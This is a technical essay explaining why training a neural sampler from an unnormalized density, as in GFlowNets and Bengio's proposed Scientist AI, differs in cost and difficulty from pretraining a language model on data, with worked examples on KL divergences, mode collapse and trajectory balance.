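# Why pretraining on data differs from training a sampler on an unnormalized density

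## Background: samples, densities and posteriors

A generative model is a computer program, now almost always a neural network, that produces new items at random, such as sentences, pictures or the shapes a molecule can take. Training adjusts the network until it produces items with the right frequencies. A large language model learns these frequencies from examples. Its developers collect an enormous body of text, and in pretraining, the first stage of training, the network learns to predict each next word. In other problems, no examples are available, but a formula assigns a score to any candidate, and the network should learn to produce candidates with probability proportional to their scores. Physicists face this problem when they simulate matter at a given temperature, and statisticians face it when they work out how strongly data support each of many hypotheses.

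Both kinds of training fit a network to a probability distribution, often with similar architectures. Some researchers now hope to train from a formula at the scale of commercial language models, so it has become worth checking whether a computing budget that is enough for one kind of training is also enough for the other.

### Scores and probabilities

The target distribution is the probability distribution that a model should reproduce. Suppose it gives outcome A probability 1/2, B 1/4, and C and D 1/8 each. A sample is one outcome drawn at random with these probabilities. A thousand samples would contain about 500 As, 250 Bs, and 125 each of C and D. Someone who sees only the samples can estimate the probabilities by counting.

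Now take away the samples and leave only a rule that returns a score for any outcome: 8 for A, 4 for B, 2 for C and 2 for D. Such a rule is an unnormalized density, written R(x). The scores are proportional to the probabilities but add up to 16 rather than 1. This total is the normalizing constant Z, and dividing by it recovers the probabilities:

p(x) = R(x) / Z, so p(A) = 8/16 = 1/2.

Dividing by Z is easy with four outcomes. But if an outcome consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, there are about 10³⁰ outcomes, and a computer that scored a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to find Z. Scoring any single outcome is still quick, and comparing two outcomes doesn't require Z. Since R(A)/R(B) = 2, A is twice as probable as B. But we can't tell from A's score of 8 alone whether A is common or rare. If an untried fifth outcome had a score of 10,000, A would hardly ever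 occur.

Knowing Z would not solve the problem either. Samples come mostly from regions of high probability, and the formula gives the density at any chosen point without showing where those regions are. The university course notes *Sampling and Monte Carlo Methods* raise the question of how to find them without evaluating the density everywhere.

When x is continuous, as with the positions of atoms, Z is an integral instead of a sum. Authors with a background in physics then usually write R(x) = exp(−E(x)) and call E the energy, so low energy means high probability. In *A Unified Framework for Data-Free One-Step Sampling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026), the learner can compute the gradient of E (the direction and steepness of its rise) at any point, but cannot draw samples from the target or evaluate a normalized probability. Computing R or its gradient at one point is called a density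 evaluation, and the number of these evaluations is the usual measure of computation in this field. Each one can take a lot of computation, and Havens, Karrer and Shaul (2026) designed the training method in *Flow Sampling* around using few energy evaluations.

### Bayes' rule produces an unnormalized density

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which gives the probability of each hypothesis h before anyone looks at the data, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the observed data D if h is true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data:

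p(h | D) = p(h) · p(D | h) / Σ p(h′) · p(D | h′),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses h′. The four outcomes from before can serve as four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1/2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 1/4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/8 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/8 |

The products are the scores 8, 4, 2 and 2 divided by 100. Z shrinks by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. So prior times likelihood is an unnormalized density R(h), and the sum in the denominator is its Z. We can compute the numerator for one hypothesis if we can write it down and work out how well it predicts the data, but computing the denominator requires doing this for every hypothesis.

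Bayesian inference also uses data, but the data enter through the likelihood, as part of the formula for R. The posterior is a distribution over hypotheses, so a statistician can have a million measurements without having a single sample from it. A language model's training text, by contrast, consists of examples of what the model should produce, at roughly the frequencies with which it should produce them.

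### Two ways to measure the error

To train a model one needs a number for how far its distribution q is from the target p. The common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which has two versions because swapping p and q changes the result. The forward KL is an average over samples from the target:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log [ p(x) / q(x) ].

The reverse KL is an average over the model's own samples:

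KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · log [ q(x) / p(x) ].

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the model matches the target exactly and positive otherwise, but different errors make them large. Suppose a model produces A two thirds of the time and B one third of the time, and never C or D. Its forward KL is infinite because the target contains outcomes to which the model gives zero probability. Its reverse KL is only 0.42 bits (with logarithms to base 2), even though it misses a quarter of the target's probability, because it produces only outcomes that belong to the target and gives A and B in the right ratio. Now suppose another model produces all four outcomes in the right proportions, but a tenth of its output has a score of zero. Its forward KL is 0.15 bits and its reverse KL is infinite.

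Which version a trainer can use depends on the information at hand. The physicist Marylou Gabrié (2026), in *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling*, sets out the algebra. Up to a constant that does not depend on the model, the forward KL is the average of −log q(x) over samples from the target. A dataset supplies those samples, and minimizing this average over a dataset is maximum-likelihood training, the ordinary way to pretrain a language model. The reverse KL can be rewritten as

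KL(q ‖ p) = average over the model's samples of [ log q(x) − log R(x) ] + log Z.

The trainer can sample from the model and compute R, and training can ignore log Z because it is constant. An unnormalized density is therefore enough to minimize the reverse KL, at least for models whose output probabilities can be computed. The drawback is the leniency in the example above, which in practice can become mode collapse, where the model covers only some of the target's modes (regions of high probability separated by regions of low probability).

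### Getting samples from a formula

Statisticians and physicists were drawing samples from unnormalized densities long before they had neural networks. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which Murray (2007) traces to Metropolis and colleagues in 1953, does this with a random walk. At each step the algorithm proposes a move from the current point x to another point x′ and accepts it with probability min(1, R(x′)/R(x)); otherwise it stays at x. On the four outcomes, if every other outcome is equally likely to be proposed, the walk always accepts a move from B to A but accepts a move from A to B only half the time, so in the long run it spends twice as much time at A as at B. The rule needs only ratios, so Z never appears, as the Cambridge lecture slides *Unsupervised Learning* point out. However, most practical versions take small steps, and a walk that has reached one mode may take impossibly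 long to cross to another. Gabrié gives the example of protein folding, where local simulations remain stuck in intermediate shapes and in practice do not find the folded one.

Annealing makes it easier to cross between modes by moving through a series of distributions, from one that is easy to sample to the target. A common method is to raise the scores to a power that increases from 0 to 1. At power 0 all four outcomes score 1 and are equally likely; at power 1/2 the scores are about 2.8, 2, 1.4 and 1.4; at power 1 they are the original 8, 4, 2 and 2. A sampler can move easily between outcomes at the start and use what it has found as the differences grow. This is one of the best general remedies for separated modes, though Gabrié cautions that much depends on the choice of intermediate distributions. For example, a protein unfolds completely when heated far enough, and its shapes then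 carry little information about the folded state.

An MCMC run samples from one posterior. When the data change, so does the posterior, and a new run is needed. Amortized inference instead trains a network once, which takes considerable computation, so that it can then draw approximate samples for many datasets with little further computation. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes the extra computation for each new dataset as negligible. If training takes as much computation as a thousand MCMC runs, the network starts to save computation after about a thousand datasets, but only if the new datasets resemble those it was trained on. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), a paper on amortized inference for a psychological model of quick decisions, notes that a trained network also learns the structure of its training data, such as the number of parameters and the amount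 of data, and that training a new network for each design cancels much of the saving.

Networks of this kind are amortized samplers. One family, generative flow networks or GFlowNets, builds an object piece by piece. In a tutorial, Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) explain how training pushes the probability of generating each finished object x towards being proportional to its score R(x). If R is the prior times the likelihood, the network learns to sample from the posterior. Bengio's talk abstract, *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, says that such a network avoids MCMC's difficulty in moving between modes but still has to explore during training to discover them.

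### Generative modelling and sampling

Gabrié distinguishes generative modelling from sampling by what the learner starts with. People often use the terms interchangeably because both produce a program that generates random items. Generative modelling starts with a large set of samples from an unknown distribution and aims to build a model whose output resembles them. Sampling starts with a distribution whose density is given by a mathematical expression, possibly up to the constant Z, and aims to draw from exactly that distribution. In sampling, the learner therefore has to get its information from the expression, with little or no data.

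The two tasks also have different goals. A generative model should produce samples that resemble its training data, but "resemble" has no precise meaning here. Gabrié remarks in a footnote that the distribution most faithful to a dataset is the one that only repeats the training examples, so a generative model is useful because it departs from its data in sensible ways. In sampling, the target distribution is exactly defined, and any departure from it is an error. Gabrié's review is largely about using the networks of generative modelling for sampling, and many of the methods in it stay exact even when the network is imperfect, because a correction step reweights or rejects what the network proposes. An amortized sampler without such a step still has a well-defined target, but it loses this exactness, and its accuracy is limited by its training.

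### Scientist AI and the question of compute

These ideas matter outside physics and statistics largely because of Scientist AI, a design that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed as a safer alternative to AI agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a non-agentic system, which explains the world and answers questions about it but pursues no goals in it. A world model generates theories that could explain the observations, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories, weighted by their posterior probability. The prior favours short theories, falling exponentially with description length. Neural networks would have to amortize the inference, because nobody can enumerate all theories and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues regard MCMC as often slow and inaccurate. In the newest version, described in *Safety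 from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the central component takes a statement in natural language and estimates the posterior probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from LawZero, the organisation behind the design, gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output is 0.05. A language model's probabilities concern which words are likely to come next, not whether a claim is true.

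When 80,000 Hours asked Bengio in an interview how the proposed training differs from the usual kind, he said the main difference is that it aims to approximate the Bayesian posterior. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues explain that a generator of theories receives only an unnormalized version of its target, such as prior times likelihood. They call this "different from how generative AI is typically trained", which is on a dataset of examples. They also acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only on theories in narrow domains, short enough for networks much smaller than the leading language models, and that scaling them up remains to be shown. Yet in the 2026 paper, when they argue that the design need not lose a language model's predictive power, they refer in passing to "the same dataset and compute as standard LLMs".

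It is not obvious what it would mean to train a language model and a sampler with "the same compute". Pretraining compute is roughly the arithmetic needed to pass one piece of text through the network and adjust its weights, multiplied by the number of pieces. Training a sampler also requires density evaluations. For a theory of the world, one evaluation means checking the theory against the data, and Bengio and colleagues expect that at scale the likelihood will itself contain a sum too large to compute, so even R would be an approximation. The sampler also has to find the candidates to evaluate, and early in training most of them may be worthless. Two training runs could therefore use the same number of arithmetic operations while one network learns from far fewer useful examples, or they could use equally many examples and differ widely in compute. Another option is to give each network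 enough compute to get equally close to its own target, but then somebody has to work out how much of the sampler's compute goes into finding examples, which a language model gets from its training data.

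## What a data sample gives a learner

A page of text from the web is one draw from the distribution that a language model should learn, because somebody wrote it. The developers know nothing else about the page, which comes without a score or a probability. The draw is still enough to minimize the forward KL, as a few lines of algebra show.

### Next-word prediction minimizes the forward KL

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability that a model gives to a whole text x is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn:

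q(x) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · q(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Any distribution over texts can be factored this way, as Gabrié notes, so predicting one token at a time does not limit what a model could in principle represent. Pretraining minimizes the average of −log q(next token | earlier tokens) over all positions in the training text, a loss that Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write out in full in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. For a single text x, these terms sum to −log q(x).

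The forward KL splits into two parts:

KL(p ‖ q) = −Σ p(x) · log q(x) + Σ p(x) · log p(x) = H(p, q) − H(p).

H(p, q) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log q(x) over samples from the target. H(p) is the entropy of the target, which measures how unpredictable the target is. The entropy does not depend on the model, so anything that lowers the cross-entropy lowers the forward KL by the same amount. To estimate the cross-entropy, a trainer averages −log q(x) over a sample of texts. The target probability p(x) determines how often each text appears in the sample, but the trainer never has to compute it.

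Take the four outcomes from before, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and a model that gives each of them 1/4. Its cross-entropy is 2 bits, the entropy of the target is 1.75 bits, and the forward KL is the difference, 0.25 bits. A trainer who has only samples can measure the 2 bits but doesn't know how much of it training could remove. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) makes this point in general: being able to optimize the forward KL does not mean being able to evaluate it. For language, researchers have to estimate the floor by extrapolating from many training runs. In the scaling law that Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, take as their starting point, the loss is

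L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E stands for the unpredictability of language that no amount of training removes.

### One token at a time

At each position the network gives every token j in its vocabulary a score s_j, and a function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

q_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k).

The denominator is a normalizing constant, but a small one. The models in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, such a model can easily compute the roughly 128 million exponentials required, while the number of possible texts of that length has more than 5,000 digits. Since the probabilities at each step add up to one, the probabilities of all texts do too, without any need to sum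 over texts. The softmax normalizes only the model, and a network that learns from an unnormalized density can use one as well. Training on data also avoids computing the target's own constant Z, because it uses the target only through samples.

The softmax also gives the training signal a simple form. When a token occurs in the training text, the gradient step raises its score in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gave it, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own q. In the example with four outcomes and a uniform model, a draw of A raises A's score by 0.75 and lowers the other three by 0.25 each. Averaged over draws from the target, the changes are +0.25 for A, 0 for B and −0.125 each for C and D, which is exactly p − q. Each draw therefore gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of p − q.

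This works even if the model is poor. Suppose it gives D a probability of 0.001 instead of 1/8. One draw in eight from the data is still a D, and each one pushes D's score up by 0.999. If the model had to learn from its own output, it would produce D only once in a thousand draws. This is why regions that the model rarely samples contribute little to the reverse KL, as *FlowCPO* (2026), a paper on adjusting generative models to human preferences, points out. With data, the learner doesn't have to explore, because a mode that holds an eighth of the probability makes up about an eighth of every large batch, even at the start of training, when the network's output is noise.

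The learner also gets many correct answers per training step. In the experiments of Niklaus and colleagues, one batch contained 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million predictions, and the text already contained the correct next token for each. These answers stay the same as the model changes, so developers can prepare and shuffle the whole dataset before training starts. Image generators usually train on a different loss but have the same advantage. Gabrié explains that a diffusion model is trained to recover what added random noise has hidden in a training example, and the trainer already knows the answer.

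### Who drew the samples

For a language model, the target is the distribution of what people write, so everyone who writes something draws a sample from it. Some samples also depend on physical measurements, as a correct sentence about a boiling point depends on somebody's experiment. The compute budget leaves out the writing and the experiments, because the usual estimate of about 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token covers only the network's processing of the text.

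Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to hire people to write the training sets of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They deliberately kept the estimate low by assuming that people write 30 words per minute, with no time to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. At that rate, a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion and take one typist about 63,000 years without a break. Even so, the text would cost at least ten times as much as the training run for every model, about 300 times as much for GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3. Real writing costs more. Their method prices the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million.

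Kandpal and Raffel's estimate gives a sense of how much work a language model's developers get without paying for it. But they wanted to show that writers deserve payment, and a wage bill doesn't convert into FLOP. People also didn't write these texts in order to sample from anything. A posterior over theories has no comparable source of ready-made samples. Scientists mostly publish the theories they favour, and no process in the world produces theories at a rate proportional to their posterior probability.

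### What it costs to prepare data

Training data take work and computation to prepare, even for developers who don't pay the writers. Developers download web pages, remove duplicates, train classifiers to select the better pages and, increasingly, have language models rewrite them. For the model Trinity Large, the company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text and code, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Niklaus and colleagues used about 14,700 GPU-hours to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens of rewritten web text. They estimate that an earlier dataset, REWIRE, took about 352,000 GPU-hours for 400 billion tokens.

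How much compute this adds depends mainly on the size of the model that does the rewriting. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) puts the compute for generating one synthetic token at about two floating-point operations per parameter in the generator, a third of what it takes to train a model of the same size on that token. FinePhrase's generator has 1.7 billion parameters, so generating the text would add less than 1% to the compute for training a 70-billion-parameter model on it. REWIRE's generator has 70 billion parameters, so generating its text would take about 19 times as much compute as one pass of training on it for a model of 1.2 billion parameters, the size that Niklaus and colleagues mostly trained.

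So the objection is serious for small models, though developers can reuse a corpus for many other models. It is weaker against the claim that people did the sampling, because these generators start from pages that people wrote and don't have to discover what people write about, or how often. This may be why small generators do so well. When Niklaus and colleagues had models turn web pages into mathematical word problems, text from a 1-billion-parameter generator led to a slightly better average test score than text from a 27-billion-parameter one (15.3 against 14.8).

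Synthetic text is also not quite a sample from the original target. A model trained only on synthetic tutorials scored 12.3 on average, compared with 14.3 for one trained on an equal mixture of tutorials and ordinary web text. One generator began 7,619 of 10,000 outputs with the same word. *It's All Training* (2026), which describes an entirely synthetic corpus built from Wikipedia articles, reports that a single large model produced only a narrow range of questions even when the prompts varied. The developers remedied this by choosing features such as the language, difficulty and type of question at random from a separate list, and training a smaller model to follow these choices.

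Filtering also changes the target distribution. If developers keep only educational pages, the model learns the distribution of educational pages. Developers also decide how often to repeat each source. For example, a data table in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists datasets that the model was trained on between two and six times. The distribution that the model should learn is therefore partly the developers' choice, but once they have selected the data, they have samples from that distribution.

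### When the data run out

The argument for unbiased gradients relies on every batch being a fresh draw from the target. On a second pass through the same texts, the batches are draws from the dataset, and the gradient pushes the model towards reproducing the dataset. But according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes are close to lossless, and that the gains from more compute shrink quickly after that.

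Further repetition can do harm. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, gave their models only 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With standard settings, too many passes made the loss on new text rise again, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters ended up worse than one with 600 million. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and found that they could describe the damage by adding a penalty to the scaling law. In its simplest form the penalty is

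P · R · N / U,

where R is the number of extra passes, N the number of parameters, U the number of distinct tokens, and P a constant fitted to the results. Large models therefore suffer sooner from repetition. Even so, a larger model with fewer passes can be the better use of compute. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the older law, which treats repeated tokens as new, recommends 700 million parameters and ten passes. A more detailed version of the new law recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and when Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, the larger one predicted text better (a perplexity of 17.7 against 20.4, where lower is better).

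Better methods get more out of the same text. Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of several models and used up to 30 times the usual strength of weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small. They estimate that the standard recipe would need about five times as much data to match the result. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, gave models a tenth of the recommended amount of text and trained a generator to rewrite it. The rewritten text could replace 3.4 to 5.2 times as many distinct tokens as plain repetition could. They conclude that repetition leaves much of the information in a corpus unused. However, the generator started from a model that had already learned from far more text, so it may have added some outside knowledge, even though it was rewarded for staying faithful to the source.

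It is harder to say how scarce data are for the largest models. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Over five years, that would mean 16% more text and about a thousand times more compute. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effective stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens and projected that language models would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. But Kandpal and Raffel wrote in 2025 that training sets were still a small fraction of the text on the internet. The experiments on repetition also mostly create scarcity artificially, with at most a few billion tokens. Shortages probably come first where good text is rare. Lovelace and colleagues name mathematics, code and languages with little written material, and *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*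 (Stan, 2026) reports that even Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content.

### Rare modes and false statements

A finite dataset can miss a rare mode. If one text in a million is of a certain kind, a dataset of a million texts has a 37% chance of containing no example. Even when the dataset contains examples, the forward KL only weakly penalizes a model for getting their frequency wrong. A softmax never gives a text a probability of exactly zero, so the forward KL stays finite. If a model generates this kind of text a thousand times too rarely, its forward KL rises by only about 0.00001 bits per text.

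Networks can also store only a limited amount of their training data. *It's All Training* cites an estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter for pure memorization, or about 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a large gap in factual knowledge between the smaller and larger versions of the model and attributes it to the number of parameters. So although the data contain all but the rarest modes in roughly the right proportions, a small network may not retain them all.

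Learning from data has a more basic limit for anyone who wants a model to tell what is true. If nine out of ten texts on a subject repeat an error, a model with a forward KL of zero repeats it nine times out of ten. A posterior might assign the error a low probability, because the writers may have copied from each other. Developers can correct for some of this by changing the data. In the synthetic corpus of *It's All Training*, 20% of the questions in the part that teaches facts call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, so that the model doesn't learn that every question has a confident answer. This improves the model's behaviour, but the model still learns the frequencies of a corpus.

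In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu see a related problem in using one network both to store knowledge and to draw conclusions from it. The amount of real data limits how large a network for storing knowledge can usefully be, since a larger one overfits. They propose training a separate network to draw conclusions, using computer-generated questions and checks of its answers against the stored knowledge. Only the available compute would limit the number of such questions.

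## What an unnormalized density gives a learner

A trainer who has an unnormalized density R(x) can evaluate any candidate, as often as the computing budget allows, without being limited by the size of a dataset. In their GFlowNet tutorial, Bengio and colleagues conclude that the quality of training depends on how much compute is available for evaluating R. They write that developers can make the network as large as their resources allow without worrying much about overfitting, and that the real danger is underfitting.

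Scores are also more precise than samples. Two density evaluations are enough to establish that one outcome is a million times as probable as another, while counting samples takes millions of them just to see the rarer outcome a few times. But R only scores candidates and doesn't supply them. A score near zero at a random point rules out that point and gives hardly any indication of where to look next. With continuous candidates, the gradient of R gives the direction in which the score rises, but following it leads only to the top of a nearby mode.

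Each score also covers a whole object. In pretraining, a text of 1,000 tokens provides a correct answer for each of 1,000 predictions. If a network writes out a theory in 1,000 tokens, R returns a single number, and it isn't obvious which of the 1,000 choices raised or lowered it.

### Grading the model's own samples

The simplest source of candidates is the network itself, and this is how trainers minimize the reverse KL. At each step they draw a batch of samples from the model, evaluate R once at each sample, and estimate the gradient as the average of

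[ log q(x) − log R(x) ] · ∇ log q(x).

Here ∇ log q(x) is the direction of change in the network's parameters that makes x more probable. Training moves against the gradient, so samples with a low bracketed value become more common and samples with a high one become rarer. Trainers usually subtract an average from the bracketed value to make the estimate less noisy. For the four outcomes with scores 8, 4, 2 and 2, and a model that gives each a probability of 1/4, the bracketed values are −5 for A, −4 for B, and −3 for C and D (in bits). The average is −3.75, so A becomes much more common, B becomes slightly more common, and C and D become rarer.

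Trainers can also use the gradient of R if the model is a normalizing flow. This is a network that turns random noise into samples through invertible steps, which keeps q(x) computable. Trainers use the gradient to adjust the network so that each sample moves towards a higher score. Gabrié notes that this is called "training by energy" in molecular simulation.

Under the reverse KL, however, an outcome that the model rarely produces hardly affects training. Data push an outcome by p − q on average, while the reverse KL pushes it by q times the amount by which its bracket lies below the average. Suppose again that the model gives D a probability of 0.001 instead of 1/8, and has A, B and C in the right proportions. Data push D up by 0.124 on average, and the reverse KL pushes it up by only 0.005. If the model gives D a probability of one in a million, the push from data is still about 1/8,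 but the push from the reverse KL falls to about 0.00001.

### Trajectory balance

GFlowNets build an object step by step and receive a score only at the end. Early training losses for them compared neighbouring steps, so information from the final score travelled back slowly through a long sequence. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed a loss that covers the whole sequence in one equation. For objects that can be built in only one order, such as a text written from left to right, it is

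L(x) = ( log Z′ + log q(x) − log R(x) )²,

where Z′ is an extra number that the trainer adjusts along with the network. (If several orders lead to the same object, as when a chemist could add the parts of a molecule in different orders, the loss has a further term for the order taken.) The loss is zero when Z′ · q(x) = R(x). If this holds for every x, adding up both sides over all x gives Z′ = Z, because the model's probabilities sum to one. Then q(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the target.

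In the basic algorithm, the network generates one object, the trainer evaluates R once at the finished object, and a gradient step adjusts the network and Z′. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) proved that when the network generates its own training sequences, the sampler's average gradient is twice that of the reverse KL. Z′ replaces the average that trainers subtract to reduce noise. The advantage of trajectory balance must therefore come from training on points other than the model's own samples. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) points out that on the model's own samples, trajectory balance shares the reverse KL's tendency to concentrate on a few modes.

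### A sampler that misses half of the target

Suppose the target has two modes, A and B, each containing many outcomes whose scores add up to 1. Then Z is 2, and a correct sampler produces outcomes from each mode half the time. Suppose another sampler has learned the relative probabilities within A perfectly but puts a total probability of only 0.000001 on B. It can set Z′ = 1, which makes its loss almost zero everywhere in A because q(x) is almost equal to R(x) there. In B the loss is about 191, the square of the natural logarithm of 0.000001, but the sampler hardly ever produces outcomes from B, so the loss averaged over its own samples is about 0.0002.

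About one in 31,000 batches of 32 of these samples includes a point from B. If the trainer had data, half of all samples would come from B, and only about one batch in four billion would miss it. In a run of 10,000 batches, a sampler that stayed in this state would have a 73% chance of never reaching B, and training would then proceed as if B did not exist.

The forward KL of this sampler is about 9 bits, and its reverse KL is 1 bit. The trainer can't detect even that 1 bit, because they can measure only the average of log q(x) − log R(x). That average is 0 here and would be −1 bit for a perfect sampler, but the trainer would need Z to know that the minimum is −1. (A later section discusses how bounds on Z can help.) One in a million is also a high estimate for the probability of sampling a well-separated mode. For example, a bell curve centred on A puts less than 10⁻⁷⁰ of its probability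 more than 18 standard deviations away.

This is consistent with the theorems about these losses. Whitammer and colleagues prove that a sampler with zero loss on every possible sequence samples exactly from the target. Fully minimizing the average loss is also enough, provided that every possible sequence has a positive probability of being a training point. The sampler in the example meets this condition because it can reach B. The theorem describes where the average loss is lowest, but it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will get there in a practical number of steps.

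A loss that punishes missing modes more severely doesn't remove the problem. Fawkes and Hartford show how to replace the square with other functions, so that the average gradient on the model's own samples matches that of other divergences, including the forward KL. With Δ = log Z′ + log q(x) − log R(x), the forward KL version is

e^(−Δ) + Δ − 1.

On average, this pushes B up about as strongly as data would. But in the example, the push comes from roughly one draw in a million and is then about a million times the usual size, so most training runs of moderate length would never include such a draw. These losses should help more when the model already samples the missing modes occasionally. On a synthetic grid with separated modes, Fawkes and Hartford found more modes with these losses than with the squared loss.

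### Training on other points

On-policy training uses the model's own samples, and off-policy training uses points from any other source. The reverse KL is an average over the model's own samples, so a trainer who draws points from another distribution μ has to multiply each point's contribution by q(x)/μ(x) to keep the gradient correct. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) notes that this usually makes the gradient very noisy. In the two-mode example, the weights also cancel the benefit of exploring. If μ draws from B half the time, the weight of those points is 0.000001/0.5, so on average B contributes exactly as little as before.

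Trajectory balance needs no such weights, because Z′ · q(x) should equal R(x) at every point, however the trainer obtained it. If half the training points come from B, the average loss in the example rises from 0.0002 to about 95, and almost all the gradient corrects the mistake. This can make a large difference in practice. Whitammer and colleagues tested both losses on a posterior over causal graphs with five variables, which is small enough to compute exactly. The error was about 0.0005 with off-policy trajectory balance, 0.28 with the on-policy version, and 0.66 with the off-policy reverse KL.

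The choice of μ still matters after the sampler has visited every mode. A network too small to fit all of R has to make errors somewhere, and μ determines which errors count most.

But being allowed to train on points from B does not help the learner find B. In experiments, Whitammer and colleagues got exploratory points by mixing random actions into the network's choices, or by making the network less likely to stop early, which led it to more distant parts of a grid. Trainers can also flatten the network's probabilities, or start from good objects they already have and work backwards to a sequence of steps that would build them. Random actions work if modes are large or close to what the network already does, but they are much less useful if B is one particular theory among 10³⁰. Whitammer and colleagues leave the best choice of exploratory policy to further research, and the next section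 considers how much computation the search can take.

### Fitting the network to Markov chains

A trainer can instead produce a dataset with MCMC and fit the network to it by maximum likelihood, as in pretraining. Gabrié describes an adaptive version that alternates between the two. Several chains explore the target with small local steps. At regular intervals the network proposes a jump to an entirely new point x′, and the chain accepts it with probability

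min( 1, R(x′) · q(x) / [ R(x) · q(x′) ] ).

From time to time, the trainer refits the network to all the points the chains have visited. Deciding whether to accept each move requires evaluating the density, and many local methods also use the gradient of R at every step.

The jumps allow the network to learn the right proportions even if the chains start in the wrong ones. Suppose modes A and B have equal mass, but nine tenths of the chains start in A and one tenth in B, and the network has learned these proportions. A chain in A always accepts a proposed move to B, because the network proposes B too rarely. A chain in B accepts a proposed move to A only one time in nine. At first, 9% of all chains move from A to B in each round of jumps and only 1% move back. The net movement toward B continues until half the chains are in each mode. The scores provide this correction without requiring Z.

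However, each mode needs at least one chain that starts in it. If all the chains start in A, local moves may never reach B. The network then learns only about A and proposes points only from A, so its jumps don't help either. Gabrié calls this the main limitation of the approach. She also notes that the network can forget a rare mode if some training batches leave it out, which trainers can prevent by including points from each known mode in every batch. An earlier method she describes adds a maximum-likelihood term from short chains to the reverse KL, but those chains also start near modes that are already known.

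### Regression on weighted guesses

A diffusion model turns noise into a sample by gradually removing the noise. At each noisy point, it needs the gradient of the log density of the noised target, which gives the direction to move. Iterated denoising energy matching (iDEM) estimates this gradient from the unnormalized density R, without training examples.

For each noisy point, the trainer draws several clean candidates that could have produced it, evaluates R and its gradient at each, and averages the gradients of log R with weights proportional to R. If R is 8, 1 and 1 at three candidates, their gradients get weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The network learns to predict this average by ordinary regression. The network then generates new samples, which go into a buffer, and the trainer adds noise to buffered samples to get the next training points.

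iDEM therefore uses many density evaluations for each training point. With 100 candidates per point, a batch of 1,000 points costs 100,000 evaluations. In return, the trainer doesn't have to simulate the whole path from noise to sample to compute the loss, and is free to choose where to apply it. He, Du and colleagues (2025), in *No Trick, No Treat*, list both advantages but note that the estimate is biased. Dividing by the sum of the weights causes this bias, which shrinks as the number of candidates grows. In high dimensions almost all candidates may have negligible scores, and one lucky guess then determines the whole average. Gabrié does not expect the estimator to scale well for this kind of reason. She describes the method as robust to mode collapse when the trainer knows where the modes are and can fill the initial buffer accordingly.

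Many other diffusion samplers minimize the reverse KL or a loss related to trajectory balance over whole paths from noise to sample. He et al. found that nearly all the successful ones build the gradient of R into the network, so that even an untrained sampler moves towards higher scores. Most of the samplers they tested failed to cover a simple target without it. Building in the gradient means evaluating it at every step of a path, so a single training sample from a 100-step path takes 100 gradient evaluations. He et al. warn that this can require a prohibitive amount of computation in some applications.

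### Training through a series of easier targets

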